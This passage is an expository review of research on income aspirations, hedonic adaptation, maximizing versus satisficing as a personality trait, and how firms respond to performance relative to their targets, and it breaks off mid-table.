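Adaptation and rising aspirations can each happen without the other, though writers often don't separate them. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026), for example, describes adaptation as a return to a baseline level of well-being and then adds that people's expectations and desires rise with their incomes. A man who moves to a bigger apartment may stop noticing the extra room within a year and still say that his old place was all he needed. He has adapted, but his aspiration level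 hasn't risen. His sister's aspiration level has risen if she decides that nobody could live decently in less than her own bigger apartment, even if she enjoys it every day for ten years.

Surveys of life satisfaction can't easily separate the two, because the standard people judge their lives by may change. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* quotes Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger, who called this an "aspirations treadmill". If the sister's standard rises with her circumstances, she may eventually report no more satisfaction than before, even though her days are more pleasant.

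### What people call a sufficient income

In *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, Stutzer (2003) used interviews from the early 1990s in which more than 6,000 Swiss residents were asked what monthly income they would consider sufficient for their household. The average answer was 4,422 francs, while the average household income was 5,653 francs. By this measure the average household already had more than enough, though presumably most people would still have accepted a raise. Stutzer concedes that the answers may not capture people's full aspirations, but argues that the answers only need to rise and fall with those aspirations.

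Households with 10 percent more income named a sufficient income that was 4.2 percent higher, an elasticity of 0.42. Suppose a household earns 5,000 francs a month and considers 4,000 sufficient. If its income doubles to 10,000 and its standard follows this pattern, it will consider about 5,350 sufficient. Meeting that standard will take 54 percent of its income, down from 80 percent. With an elasticity of one, the standard would also double, and meeting it would still take 80 percent. An elasticity below one therefore means that wants keep rising with income, but more slowly. A further doubling of income would take the standard to about 7,160 francs.

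The income people consider sufficient also rises with the incomes around them. Among people with the same income, those in communities where the average income was 10 percent higher named a sufficient income that was 1.9 percent higher. Richer places also tend to cost more, so Stutzer compared residents who had contact with their neighbors with those who didn't. The effect was 2.3 percent for those with contact and 1.2 percent for those without. Both groups pay local prices, so at least the difference probably comes from social comparison. The effects of own and community income together imply that if everyone's income rose by 10 percent, the sufficient income would rise by about 6 percent.

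These figures compare different households, so they can't prove that a raise changes what a household wants. People with expensive tastes may work harder to pay for them, and people who understate their income may also understate their needs. Respondents' accounts of their past finances are a little more informative. People who used to be worse off named lower figures than others with the same current income, and people who used to be better off named higher ones. The second difference was larger, which suggests that standards rise after a gain more readily than they fall after a loss.

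The same asymmetry appears in a much poorer setting. Knight and Gunatilaka (2009), in *Income, Aspirations and the Hedonic Treadmill in a Poor Society*, analyzed a survey in which about 9,000 rural Chinese households stated the minimum income they needed for a year. Households whose living standards had fallen over the past five years named an amount about 22 percent higher than households with the same current income whose living standards hadn't changed. Households whose living standards had risen named almost the same amount as those with no change, as if their wants had already risen to match their living standards.

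The elasticity of needed income with respect to actual income was about 0.2 in rural China. It rose above 0.5 when Knight and Gunatilaka used only the differences in income predicted by factors such as the father's schooling and the household's productive assets. This method reduces the influence of errors in reported income, which pull the simple estimate toward zero. But a well-educated father may also teach his children to want more, which would inflate the higher estimate. Knight and Gunatilaka give no elasticity for neighbors' income, but they found that people who compared themselves mainly with others outside their village said they needed about 10 percent more income.

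### How much satisfaction do rising wants cost?

Knight and Gunatilaka connect wants and happiness with a simple model. Happiness *H* rises with income *Y* and falls with the income a person aspires to, *A*:

*H* = *aY* − *bA*.

If aspirations are a fixed proportion of income, so that *A* = *cY*, then

*H* = (*a* − *bc*)*Y*.

When *bc* equals *a*, a higher income brings no lasting gain in happiness, because rising aspirations cancel the initial gain. If *b* is zero, wants can grow as fast as income without reducing happiness.

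The Swiss estimates fall between these extremes. If aspirations did not change, doubling a household's income would raise life satisfaction by about 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. Rising aspirations reduce that gain by about 0.11 points, to slightly less than 0.2. In rural China, they offset less than a fifth of the gain, even though the elasticity is higher there.

Unhappy people may also say they need more money because they hope it would help, in which case the aspirations aren't causing the unhappiness. Stutzer left out the 137 least satisfied respondents and found a somewhat smaller effect that was still statistically significant. When Knight and Gunatilaka tried to isolate the effect of aspirations on happiness, their estimates became too imprecise to settle the question.

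### Ten goods on a card

Richard Easterlin, an American economist, noticed in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans hadn't become happier on average as the country grew richer. His explanation is that wants keep pace with income. *Explaining happiness* (Easterlin, 2003) tested this explanation with national surveys from 1978 and 1994. Respondents said which items on a card were part of "the good life" as they saw it, and then which ones they had. Ten of the items were expensive goods such as a home, a car, travel abroad and a swimming pool.

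The surveys questioned different people each time, but Easterlin could compare samples of the same generation 16 years apart.

| Age in 1978 | Age in 1994 | Goods owned | Goods wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 30–44 | 1.7, then 3.1 | 4.4, then 5.6 |
| 30–44 | 45–59 | 2.5, then 3.2 | 4.3, then 5.4 |
| 45–59 | 60 and over | 3.0, then 3.2 | 4.4, then 5.0 |

By 1994, the average number of goods people owned had risen by 0.8, and the number they wanted had risen by 1.0. Easterlin concludes that new wants replace satisfied ones about one for one. As people acquired homes and cars, more of them said they wanted vacation homes and swimming pools, which few ever got. Better-educated people gained more goods over the period, and their wants also rose more.

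But the table can be explained at least as well by a change in what Americans in general considered a good life, which would have affected people whether or not they had acquired much themselves. In 1978 the oldest group owned almost twice as many goods as the youngest, yet both wanted 4.4. Over the next 16 years the oldest group gained only 0.2 goods but wanted 0.6 more, and owning more can't explain most of that rise.

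Easterlin cites surveys that asked how much income a family of four needs to get along. Over 36 years, the amount people named rose about as fast as actual income, which is faster than the Swiss elasticities would predict, even with the effect of neighbors' income included. Comparisons between households at one time may therefore understate how much a whole society's standard rises over a generation.

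Unlike their material wants, people's wants for family life didn't grow with their incomes. They didn't come to want more children or become more likely to want a college education for them. People also didn't readily give up wants they couldn't satisfy. More than half of widowed and divorced people aged 45 and over still said a happy marriage was part of the good life.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the survey data behind Easterlin's work, using all 11,865 respondents and their actual incomes. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. In a separate essay, *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain criticizes the earlier studies for using selected age groups and for using education in place of income. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want, so someone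 who has everything on the list may still want something else, such as a boat. Bain replies that Easterlin's studies had the same limitation. He also points to broader questions in the survey, where only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because richer people can have fewer unmet wants than poorer people in any given year while everyone's list of wants grows from one decade to the next. According to Bain, the share of people who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s.

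### Choosing a prize

Bain and Bongiorno had earlier asked people directly how much money would be enough. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes their survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and chose among hypothetical lotteries to pay for it. The prizes went up by factors of ten from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every lottery had the same odds, so a smaller prize wasn't easier to win.

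Someone with unlimited wants should choose the $100 billion. Between 8 and 39 percent of people did, depending on the country. In most countries the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less. Younger people were more likely to choose the $100 billion, but the choice didn't vary meaningfully with education or socioeconomic status.

The main weakness of the study is that the prizes were hypothetical. People gave up nothing by turning down $99.99 billion, and some may have wanted to appear modest. Others may have feared that extreme wealth would bring danger or unwelcome attention, and might want more than $10 million without those side effects. The list of prizes may also have influenced the answers, since $10 million was near the middle.

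Even people who answer sincerely are giving only their present aim. A teacher who says $1 million would be enough hasn't had $1 million, and she may revise the figure once she has it. The survey is good evidence that most people don't think of their wants as endless. Researchers would need to ask the same people again after they became richer to find out whether their aims would stay the same.

### Does the happiness wear off?

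The best-known evidence for hedonic adaptation is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They found that people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in a lottery the previous year were about as satisfied with their lives as people who hadn't won. They also interviewed 29 people paralyzed in accidents, who, as Easterlin points out, rated themselves significantly less happy than the 22 controls. Later writers nevertheless often cited the study as proof that people adapt completely even to paralysis. With samples this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of winning.

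Larger studies follow the same people for years. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, used annual surveys of 7,812 West Germans. They estimated how a person's life satisfaction depended on household income in the current year and each of the previous four. If people adapt, a rise in income should increase satisfaction at first, and the estimates for earlier years should be negative, offsetting some or all of the increase.

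Di Tella and colleagues found this pattern. In the version they published in 2010, doubling household income raised satisfaction by about 0.16 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and roughly 0.10 points of this disappeared over the next four years. The remaining 0.06 points were not statistically significant, so the permanent gain could be small or zero. People did not adapt in the same way to getting a more prestigious job. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income beyond "Basic Needs"* (2008), Di Tella and MacCulloch found adaptation among wealthy Germans and in the richer half of European nations, where it could take more than five years.

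Kaiser (2018), in *People do not adapt to income changes*, reexamined the German data with 15 more years of surveys, added data from Britain, and found no significant adaptation in either country. Most earlier studies used total household income, which often changes because the household itself changes. If a woman's partner moves in and brings a salary, for example, the household's income rises but now has to support two people. Kaiser found that a larger household reduces satisfaction only slightly at first and much more later. Earlier studies allowed for the delayed effects of income but usually not for those of household size, so this later drop in satisfaction looked like a fading benefit of income.

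This would also explain why two earlier studies found adaptation when they used total household income but not when they adjusted it for the number of people sharing it. A third study, by Maarten Vendrik in 2013, found adaptation even with adjusted income, but that result disappeared when Kaiser also accounted for whether the person's partner had a job.

*People do not adapt* (Kaiser, 2020), the published version, reaches the same conclusion about other people's incomes. Satisfaction falls when comparable people earn more, and this effect doesn't fade and may grow. In the 2018 version, the long-run gain in satisfaction from a person's own income and the loss from others' income roughly cancel out. Satisfaction would then barely change if everyone got richer together, so hedonic adaptation isn't needed to explain Easterlin's flat trend.

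### Lottery winners, many years later

Incomes in the German and British surveys changed for many reasons, and some of these, such as a promotion or a new partner, could affect happiness directly. A lottery prize, by contrast, depends on luck. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a major draw and compared winners with matched controls. They registered their methods in advance, which left them less room to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

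Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference lasted for more than a decade with no sign of shrinking. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The aspirations treadmill predicts the opposite, that satisfaction will fall back as standards rise while people go on feeling better. The comparison is imperfect because the happiness question didn't track people's feelings through the day. It asked them to rate themselves from extremely unhappy to extremely happy, according to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from the Swedish Institute for Social Research (SOFI).

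The lasting satisfaction is strong evidence that winners' standards didn't rise enough to cancel the gain, though they may still have risen. A winner whose idea of a sufficient income rose from $40,000 to $60,000 a year can be more satisfied than before if the prize gives her $90,000 to spend. The result also doesn't show what would happen if everyone's income rose, because the prizes left the winners' neighbors no richer.

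### A new house in the slum

TECHO, a Latin American charity, used lotteries to choose which families in 74 slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay to offer a new house. Each house had 18 square meters of floor space and insulated pine walls, and cost just under $1,000, of which the family paid a tenth. In *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) asked winners and losers which of four options they would choose: stay as they were, get a better house and own land in the same slum, move to another slum, or get a better house and own land elsewhere.

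In urban slums where winners had received their houses about 16 months earlier, losers were 56 percent more likely than winners to want a better house in the same slum. In slums where about 24 months had passed, the difference had disappeared. The losers hadn't improved their houses, and nearly all of those who wanted better housing at the start had said they couldn't afford it. Galiani and colleagues conclude that seeing their neighbors' houses raised the losers' aims, which then fell because they had no way to meet them. They can't be certain, because every slum in the study had some winners, and because the slums compared at 16 and 24 months were different ones, though they had been similar at the start.

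About as many winners wanted better housing after getting a new house as before, so the gain didn't make more of them want a further improvement. But if they had only wanted a decent house, fewer of them should have wanted better housing once they had one. The answers can't show which reading is right, because the question combined a better house with owning land, which the program didn't provide, and people weren't asked how good a house they had in mind.

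*The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) separately analyzes well-being in the same experiment. A World Economic Forum (2015) summary describes at least partial hedonic adaptation, even though the families were extremely poor and the new houses met a basic need. So the winners' satisfaction partly faded, but the share who wanted better housing did not increase.

### Separate answers for wants and happiness

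People with higher incomes say they need more, but a 10% difference in income usually comes with only about a 2% to 5% difference in stated need. Having richer neighbors raises stated need further, and people seem slower to lower it after a loss than to raise it after a gain. Over a generation, the standard a whole society considers adequate may rise as fast as income. Yet most people can name a sum that they think would always be enough, and it's rarely the largest one they are offered.

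The evidence that happiness returns to its old level after a rise in income is weaker. It came mainly from a very small study of lottery winners and from German data in which changes in household size were easy to mistake for adaptation. The Swedish lottery winners remained more satisfied many years later. There is reason to expect little gain in satisfaction for people whose peers get richer at the same time, but the evidence that they compare themselves with their peers is stronger than the evidence that they get used to the money.

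## Are maximizers and satisficers different kinds of people?

In Bain and Bongiorno's lottery survey, some people wanted $100 billion and others wanted $1 million or less. Perhaps people differ in whether they want the best in most things or only enough. Psychologists have studied this possibility mainly with questionnaires, and people who score high on maximizing tend to be less happy. But the best-known questionnaire mixes several traits, and a low score on it doesn't show that someone has an aspiration level.

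### From a procedure to a personality

Simon thought everyone satisfices, because the best option is usually out of reach. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, kept his distinction but applied it to people's goals. Someone can aim for the best option even with no hope of finding it, so some people could be maximizers while others are satisficers.

Their Maximization Scale has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One is "I never settle for second best." Others describe checking other radio stations even when the current one is fairly good, looking out for a better job however satisfying the present one is, and struggling to pick the best video to rent. A person's score is the average of her ratings, and researchers usually call people with low scores satisficers.

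Schwartz and colleagues collected answers from 1,747 people, including students at three universities, health care workers at a seminar, people at a train station and people waiting for jury duty. Maximization scores ranged from 1.15 to 6.62, with an average of 3.88. The researchers acknowledge that people differ by degree, though they often write as if there were two types.

People who scored higher on maximizing reported more regret (a correlation of 0.52), more symptoms of depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). Differences in maximizing therefore account for about 6 percent of the differences in happiness. The correlation with happiness was even weaker among 401 Canadian students, at −0.10. At the train station, maximizers were somewhat more perfectionistic than others, but perfectionists were no less happy, which suggests that demanding a lot of oneself doesn't explain why maximizers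 were less happy.

Schwartz and colleagues suggest that maximizers depend more than satisficers on comparisons with other people. A diner can tell whether a meal is good enough by her own standard, but to judge whether it is the best possible she may have to look at what everyone else is eating. To test this, they had 54 students solve anagrams next to someone secretly working for the researchers, who went either about twice as fast or half as fast as the student. Maximizers paired with the faster partner lowered their rating of their own ability by 1.71 points out of 7, while those with the slower partner raised it by 0.17. Satisficers' ratings fell by 0.79 with the faster partner and rose by 0.14 with the slower one, a difference small enough to be chance. But the maximizers' drop wasn't significantly larger than the satisficers', so this is weak evidence that the two groups react differently.

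In another experiment, 84 students proposed how to split a sum of money with a simulated partner, who could accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Maximizers and satisficers were about equally dissatisfied when the partner refused, but when the partner accepted, students with higher maximizing scores tended to be less satisfied (a correlation of −0.31).

The correlations can't show whether maximizing makes people unhappy. Schwartz and colleagues admit that unhappy people may blame their choices for how they feel and so try harder to choose well. In experiments by Ma and Roese (2014), people put in a maximizing frame of mind felt more regret and were more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen. This is some evidence that maximizing can do harm, but it concerns satisfaction with a purchase, which is much narrower than happiness with life.

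Memory may also contribute to regret. According to Tsinghua University, a 2026 study by Huang, Zeigler-Hill and Li found that maximizers have more negative memories of the options they chose and less negative memories of the ones they passed up. A maximizer who bought a good apartment may therefore come to think she should have bought one she passed up.

### Higher pay, lower satisfaction

Even if maximizers feel worse about their choices, they might choose better. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed final-year students at 11 American colleges and universities. In November 2001, 548 students who were starting to look for work rated 11 statements from the Maximization Scale, this time from 1 to 9. They answered more questions in February, when many were having interviews, and in May, when they were accepting offers.

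Students who scored in the top half for maximizing took jobs with an average starting salary of $44,515, 20 percent more than the $37,085 average for the bottom half. The maximizers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers. Yet they rated their satisfaction with the job at 7.02 out of 9, compared with 7.58 for the satisficers, and they remained less satisfied after Iyengar and colleagues accounted for salary.

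The 20 percent figure doesn't account for other differences between the groups. For example, maximizers were more likely to be men and to attend a top-ranked university. When Iyengar and colleagues controlled for gender, age, university rank, subject, grades and whether the student had accepted an offer, each extra point on the nine-point scale was associated with $2,630 more in salary. Based on the spread of scores, the average maximizer would earn very roughly $4,500 more than the average satisficer. The salary analysis covers only about 120 of the original 548 students, because many dropped out of the study or hadn't yet found a job.

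These controls don't include how much a student cared about money or where the job was. A student who insists on $45,000 and moves to New York will earn more than one who wants interesting work in a small town, even if each takes the first offer that meets her standard. Maximizers also relied more on rankings of top companies, career advisers, family and comparisons with classmates, and this reliance explained part of the salary difference. They may have chosen jobs that other people admire, and salary is easier to compare than how interesting the work is. Salary was the only feature of the job itself that the researchers measured, so it is too strong to call the maximizers' jobs objectively better.

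The maximizers' later dissatisfaction may partly reflect a generally gloomier outlook, since they already felt more stressed, worried and pessimistic in November, before most students had any offers to regret. Iyengar and colleagues explain the dissatisfaction partly by the maximizers' tendency to fantasize about jobs they weren't pursuing. But the original Maximization Scale includes a statement on fantasizing about a different life, so this explanation partly repeats what the scale was designed to measure.

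### What does the scale measure?

A person who finds it hard to buy a gift for a friend may want the perfect gift, or she may be indecisive. This ambiguity started a long dispute about the scale. Nenkov and colleagues (2008) analyzed answers from more than 5,000 people and found that the scale's statements fell into three groups that related differently to well-being.

| Part of the scale | Example | People with high scores on this part |
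|---|---|---|
| High standards | Never settling for second best | More regret, but no difference in happiness, life satisfaction or depression |
| Search for alternatives | Checking other radio stations | More regret, lower life satisfaction |
| Difficulty in deciding | Finding it hard to choose a gift | More regret, lower life satisfaction, more depression |

A total score hides these differences. Suppose Ana rates every statement about standards 7, every statement about search 4 and every statement about difficulty 1, while Ben does the reverse. If the scale has equal numbers of each kind of statement, both average 4. But Ana knows what she wants and decides easily, while Ben agonizes over things he doesn't much care about and is more likely to be unhappy.

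Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, concluded that maximizers had seemed unhappy because of the questionnaire used to identify them. They wrote a new questionnaire that mostly asked about wanting the best, and people who scored high on it reported more regret but no less satisfaction with life. Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures*, found a similar pattern in four studies but argued the opposite, that high standards weren't part of maximizing at all, because they had little to do with search or difficulty in deciding.

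Diab and colleagues report that maximizers aren't especially dissatisfied with their lives, while Rim and colleagues report that they are worse off. The teams disagree largely because they define maximizers differently. Rim's definition is odder because it would count someone who dithers over every purchase as a maximizer even if she doesn't want the best. By 2016 researchers had published 11 measures of maximizing, so a finding about "maximizers" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

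Even a questionnaire item about search is ambiguous. Changing the radio station takes one press of a button, so someone who weighs the effort of searching against its benefits would keep checking other stations, just as a maximizer would. The same person might buy the first decent washing machine she sees, because visiting another store takes an afternoon. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish people who want more from people who find it easy or enjoyable to look around.

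### Wanting the best and looking for it

Nathan Cheek and Barry Schwartz, who led the 2002 study, tried to settle the dispute in 2016 by dividing maximizing into a goal and a strategy. A maximizer has both the goal of choosing the best option and the strategy of seeking out and comparing alternatives. Regret and difficulty in deciding may be causes or results of maximizing, and including them in its definition makes it impossible to study whether maximizing leads to them.

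Cheek and Schwartz also distinguish wanting the best from having high standards. Suppose two photographers each need a camera that focuses instantly, works in the dark and weighs less than a pound. The satisficer buys the first camera that does all this. The maximizer finds the same camera and keeps looking, in case there is a better one. Their standards are equally high, but only the maximizer wants the best. Someone who wants the best camera but buys the one at the top of a magazine's ranking has the maximizer's goal but not the strategy of searching through alternatives, so she isn't a maximizer under their definition.

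If maximizing is a combination of a goal and a strategy, people who have both might differ from others in ways that neither predicts alone. Sassaman (2018), in *Who are Maximizers, Really?*, looked for such an effect on 16 outcomes in existing data and found none. Initial results from a second study, which used a new measure of search, didn't show one either. The goal and the strategy may still be worth measuring separately, but these results give no reason to think that people who have both are a distinct type.

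The distinction also shows why a low score isn't evidence of satisficing in Simon's sense. A man who disagrees with every statement on the scale may have a clear standard and stop when an option meets it, but he may instead buy whatever he bought last time, copy his brother, or not care what he gets. The 13 statements don't cover what he would consider good enough, or whether he stops looking once he has found it.

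Some researchers have therefore tried to measure satisficing directly. In *The Maximization Inventory*, Turner, Rim and colleagues (2012) added a separate satisficing scale and found that people who scored high on it tended to be better adjusted. But the scale's statements include "I accept that life often has uncertainty", which a calm maximizer could agree with. Misuraca and colleagues (2015) came closer to Simon's rule with a statement about stopping at the first alternative that works. They also wrote separate questions for people who want to make as little effort as possible, whom the original scale would probably have counted as satisficers.

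### More studies, and what shoppers do

*The Wellbeing Implications of Maximizing* (Belli, 2022), the largest review of the link between maximizing and well-being, combined 683 results from 108 papers covering 47,245 people. Maximizers generally had lower well-being, so the original finding wasn't a fluke of a few samples. Most of the analysis concerns when the gap grows or shrinks. Belli expected maximizers to be better off when something directed their attention to the process of choosing rather than the outcome, and the evidence supported this for every such factor tested.

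Belli also expected simpler choices to help, but the evidence only partly supported this. That result fits poorly with the explanation Schwartz and colleagues offered in 2002, that an overwhelming number of options makes maximizing a source of unhappiness. A maximizer who can't find the best of 200 phones has reason to feel bad, but the complexity of the choice evidently doesn't explain all of the unhappiness.

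Exhaustive search is probably the part of maximizing that matters most. *Too Many Doors, and Too Few*, a study of career decisions among young Chinese adults, summarizes earlier research as showing that it accounts for most of maximizing's link with regret and dissatisfaction. This fits the analysis by Nenkov and colleagues, though they also found that difficulty in deciding was associated with depression. Someone who wants the best and recognizes it quickly may be no worse off than a satisficer.

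Almost all of this research depends on what people say about themselves. In 2002 Schwartz and colleagues left open whether maximizers consistently behave differently when they choose. The maximizers among their students had reported considering more products and taking longer over a recent purchase, but they were relying on memory. Laboratory experiments on stopping do record the search, but most don't test whether the same person would search that way for a job or a coat.

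In *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions, and Re-Maximize More*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 2022 records from Taobao, China's largest online shopping platform, to measure how individual shoppers searched. Shoppers who maximized more were more likely to abandon a purchase before deciding and to regret a decision after making it. They also maximized more when they had to decide a second time. This result is more convincing than answers to questions about radio stations because the shoppers were spending their own money on things they wanted.

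But shopping records show the strategy more clearly than the goal. A woman who looks at 60 coats may want the best one, or she may have a strict standard that the first 59 didn't meet. Records also show regret only through actions such as returning a purchase, and people also return coats because they don't fit. The most useful finding here is that, after a disappointing purchase, most maximizers don't seem to have learned to settle for less in their second decision.

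### Is the style stable?

The best evidence of stability over time comes from 102 undergraduates who completed the Maximization Scale four times in nine months. According to Schwartz and colleagues, scores at the first session correlated at 0.81 with the second, 0.82 with the third and 0.73 with the fourth. Students who scored higher than their classmates in the fall therefore mostly still did at the end. Nine months is a short period for testing the stability of a personality trait, though. The correlations would also have been the same if every student's score had risen by a full point, so they don't rule out a change that everyone shared.

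Iyengar and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 8,000 American adults in which older people scored lower on maximizing. The job-seeking students scored higher than the adults in that survey. People may become more willing to settle as they get older, or people born earlier may always have been less inclined to maximize. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

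Maximizing also depends on what someone is choosing. Schwartz and colleagues doubt, for example, that anyone looks for the prettiest stamp to put on a tax return. They deliberately left the kind of choice vague in several of their questionnaire's statements, and they suggest that a high score might reflect maximizing in many areas of life rather than having higher standards in each. Researchers have since written a separate questionnaire for romantic relationships, but they still mostly treat maximizing as one general tendency.

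The situation matters too. *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Maximizing Mindset and its Underlying Mechanisms* (Ran, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes maximizing as both a stable trait and a temporary state that circumstances can bring on. Ma and Roese's experiments relied on the possibility of a temporary state. Shiner (2015) found that maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers with choices they couldn't reverse, but more satisfied with choices they could, at least in the short term. If that finding holds, a generous return policy might remove much of the maximizers' disadvantage.

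Evidence on culture is limited. Researchers have studied maximizing in the United States, Norway, Chile, Italy and China, among other countries, and some early results suggest that its link with well-being differs between them. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from culture and how much from the choice of questionnaire.

### Do satisficers come to want more?

A satisficer might become more demanding without deciding to look for the best. Schwartz and colleagues describe someone who takes a good-enough option, later comes across a better one by accident, and switches. After several such finds, she may end up with something close to the best. Cheek and Schwartz suggest that her standards may also rise as she sees better options, until they approach those of a maximizer.

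Switching to something better doesn't by itself mean that a person's standards have risen. A man who is content with his $30 headphones will probably use a $300 pair if a friend gives him one, but his aspiration level has risen only if he would no longer be content with the old ones.

The Maximization Scale can't detect such a rise because it doesn't measure what a person would accept. Older adults' lower scores don't suggest that decades of exposure to better products turn satisficers into maximizers, but their standards could still have risen. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people over several years what they would settle for, and check whether they still stopped looking when they found it. No such study seems to exist.

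## How do firms respond when results miss or beat their targets?

Research on firms can draw on long records that research on individual satisficers lacks. Annual accounts show how well a firm did, and industry directories often show what it changed afterwards. In more than 200 studies, researchers have used such records to test whether firms search for something better mainly when their results fall short of target. On average, firms respond slightly more the further their results fall below target. Findings differ on how firms respond to results above target, but there is little sign that they stop searching altogether.

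### A coalition with several goals

Most of this research starts from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March. The book describes the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things, whereas economists had usually treated it as a single agent that maximizes profit. Sales staff may want full warehouses so they never have to turn a customer away, while accountants want less stock because it ties up money. The coalition's members bargain to set goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and each goal has its own aspiration level.

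The coalition handles conflicts between these goals partly by attending to them one at a time. Suppose a furniture maker wants an 8 percent return on its assets and a fifth of the market. While its return is only 6 percent, its managers work on raising it and set market share aside. Once the return reaches 8 percent, they turn to market share and perhaps cut prices, which may lower the return again. As in Selten's theory, nobody needs to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other.

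When results fall below an aspiration level, a firm starts looking for a solution to that particular problem, which Cyert and March called problemistic search. The search begins close to the problem, so the furniture maker looks first at costs in the factory that is losing money. If that doesn't help, managers look further away, at new suppliers, new products or another company to buy. *Performance Feedback Theory*, a short summary of the field, points out that they may also lower the aspiration level. The search ends when they find something they expect to bring results back to the target, which is Simon's stopping rule applied to an organization.

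In good years a firm builds up slack, meaning resources beyond what its current operations need. Cyert and March used the term for payments larger than necessary to keep people in the coalition, such as generous dividends, high wages or low prices. Later researchers often measure slack as spare cash or unused credit. In a bad year the firm can cut this slack before it has to close a factory.

### The expected response curve

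If firms followed Simon's rule exactly, every firm below its aspiration level would have the same high chance of making a major change, and firms above it would have none. Researchers usually expect the chance of change to fall steadily as performance rises, and to fall faster above the aspiration level than below it. A firm that narrowly misses its target would then be almost as likely to change as one that misses it badly, while a firm that far exceeds its target would be much less likely to change than one that only just reaches it.

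Researchers expect a similar curve for risk-taking. Prospect theory supports this expectation, since people tend to take risks to avoid a loss and avoid them when they are ahead.

### Radio stations that changed format

According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), the theory had little supporting evidence for 30 years. Then in 1993 Henrich Greve, an organization researcher, realized he could test it with data he had gathered on radio stations for an unrelated dissertation. The data covered the stations' market shares and format changes, such as a switch from country music to news. Changing format is risky because a station may lose its old listeners without winning new ones.

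In the resulting 1998 paper, Greve compared each station's performance with two standards. The station's historical aspiration was a weighted average of its own past results, and its social aspiration was the average result of comparable stations. Greve had no record of what managers considered satisfactory, so he chose the weights that best fitted the data.

Greve estimated how the log-odds of a format change, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), varied with the attainment discrepancy, which is performance minus the aspiration level. He allowed a different slope on each side of each standard. Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, reprint his estimates from 16,294 observations:

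| Aspiration level | Slope below it | Slope above it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | −0.054 | −0.168 |
| Social | −0.048 | −0.187 |

Suppose a station exactly at both aspiration levels has a 10 percent chance of changing its format. With these slopes, the chance rises to 13.1 percent at three units of performance below both levels, and falls to 7.2 percent at one unit above them and 3.7 percent at three units above. Performing above the aspiration levels therefore reduced the chance of a format change more than performing below them increased it.

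The estimates fit the bent curve well, but not the step. Under a strict stopping rule, a station one unit above target and one three units above should behave alike, because both have done well enough. One possible reason they differ is that the second station has a larger safety margin, so it will probably still be above its target if its audience shrinks next year.

### When failure threatens survival

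A firm that has fallen far below its target may become less willing to change. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threats make organizations rigid because anxious managers take in less information, consider fewer options and rely on what they already know.

James March and Zur Shapira explained how missing a target could make managers either bolder or more cautious. In their account, managers shift their attention between the target and the survival point, the level of results at which the firm fails. A manager who is focused on the target takes risks to close the gap, but one who is focused on survival avoids the same risks because another loss could put the firm out of business.

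Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, tested this idea on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. They reasoned that small firms have fewer resources to absorb losses, so their managers would think about survival sooner. The estimates imply that if return on equity were 10 percentage points below a firm's historical aspiration, the smallest firm, with 538 workers, would end up with machinery worth about 7 percent less than if it had met its target. The largest, Mitsubishi, with 78,104 workers, would have about 31 percent more.

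The study covers only 178 firm-years, and the result for large firms is fragile. Large firms didn't significantly change their overall factory expansion when return on assets was low, and results relative to other shipbuilders had no clear effect on large or small firms. The result for small firms is more consistent, and it held when Audia and Greve accounted for cash flow. They also found that expansion strained small firms' finances more than large firms'. But that strain would give even a profit-maximizing owner a reason for caution, so the study is better evidence that danger affects firms' decisions than that managers shift their attention as March and Shapira described.

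Some firms that miss their targets overstate their results instead of changing how they operate. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Improving organisations through performance feedback*, Greve says that results below aspiration levels seem to drive accounting restatements, because firms had reported better performance than they had achieved.

### When success pays for search

A firm that beats its targets has no shortfall to set off problemistic search, but it has more money for other kinds of search. *Performance Feedback Theory* distinguishes two of them. In slack search, a firm uses spare resources to try things that no current problem calls for. Institutionalized search is the regular work of research and development departments, which follows the firm's long-term strategy. A drug company with plenty of cash might back an unlikely treatment because it can afford to lose the money. Its laboratories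 would continue their usual work whether or not the company met last year's profit target.

The main explanations therefore lead to different predictions at the two ends of the curve:

| Explanation | Far below the target | Far above the target |
|---|---|---|
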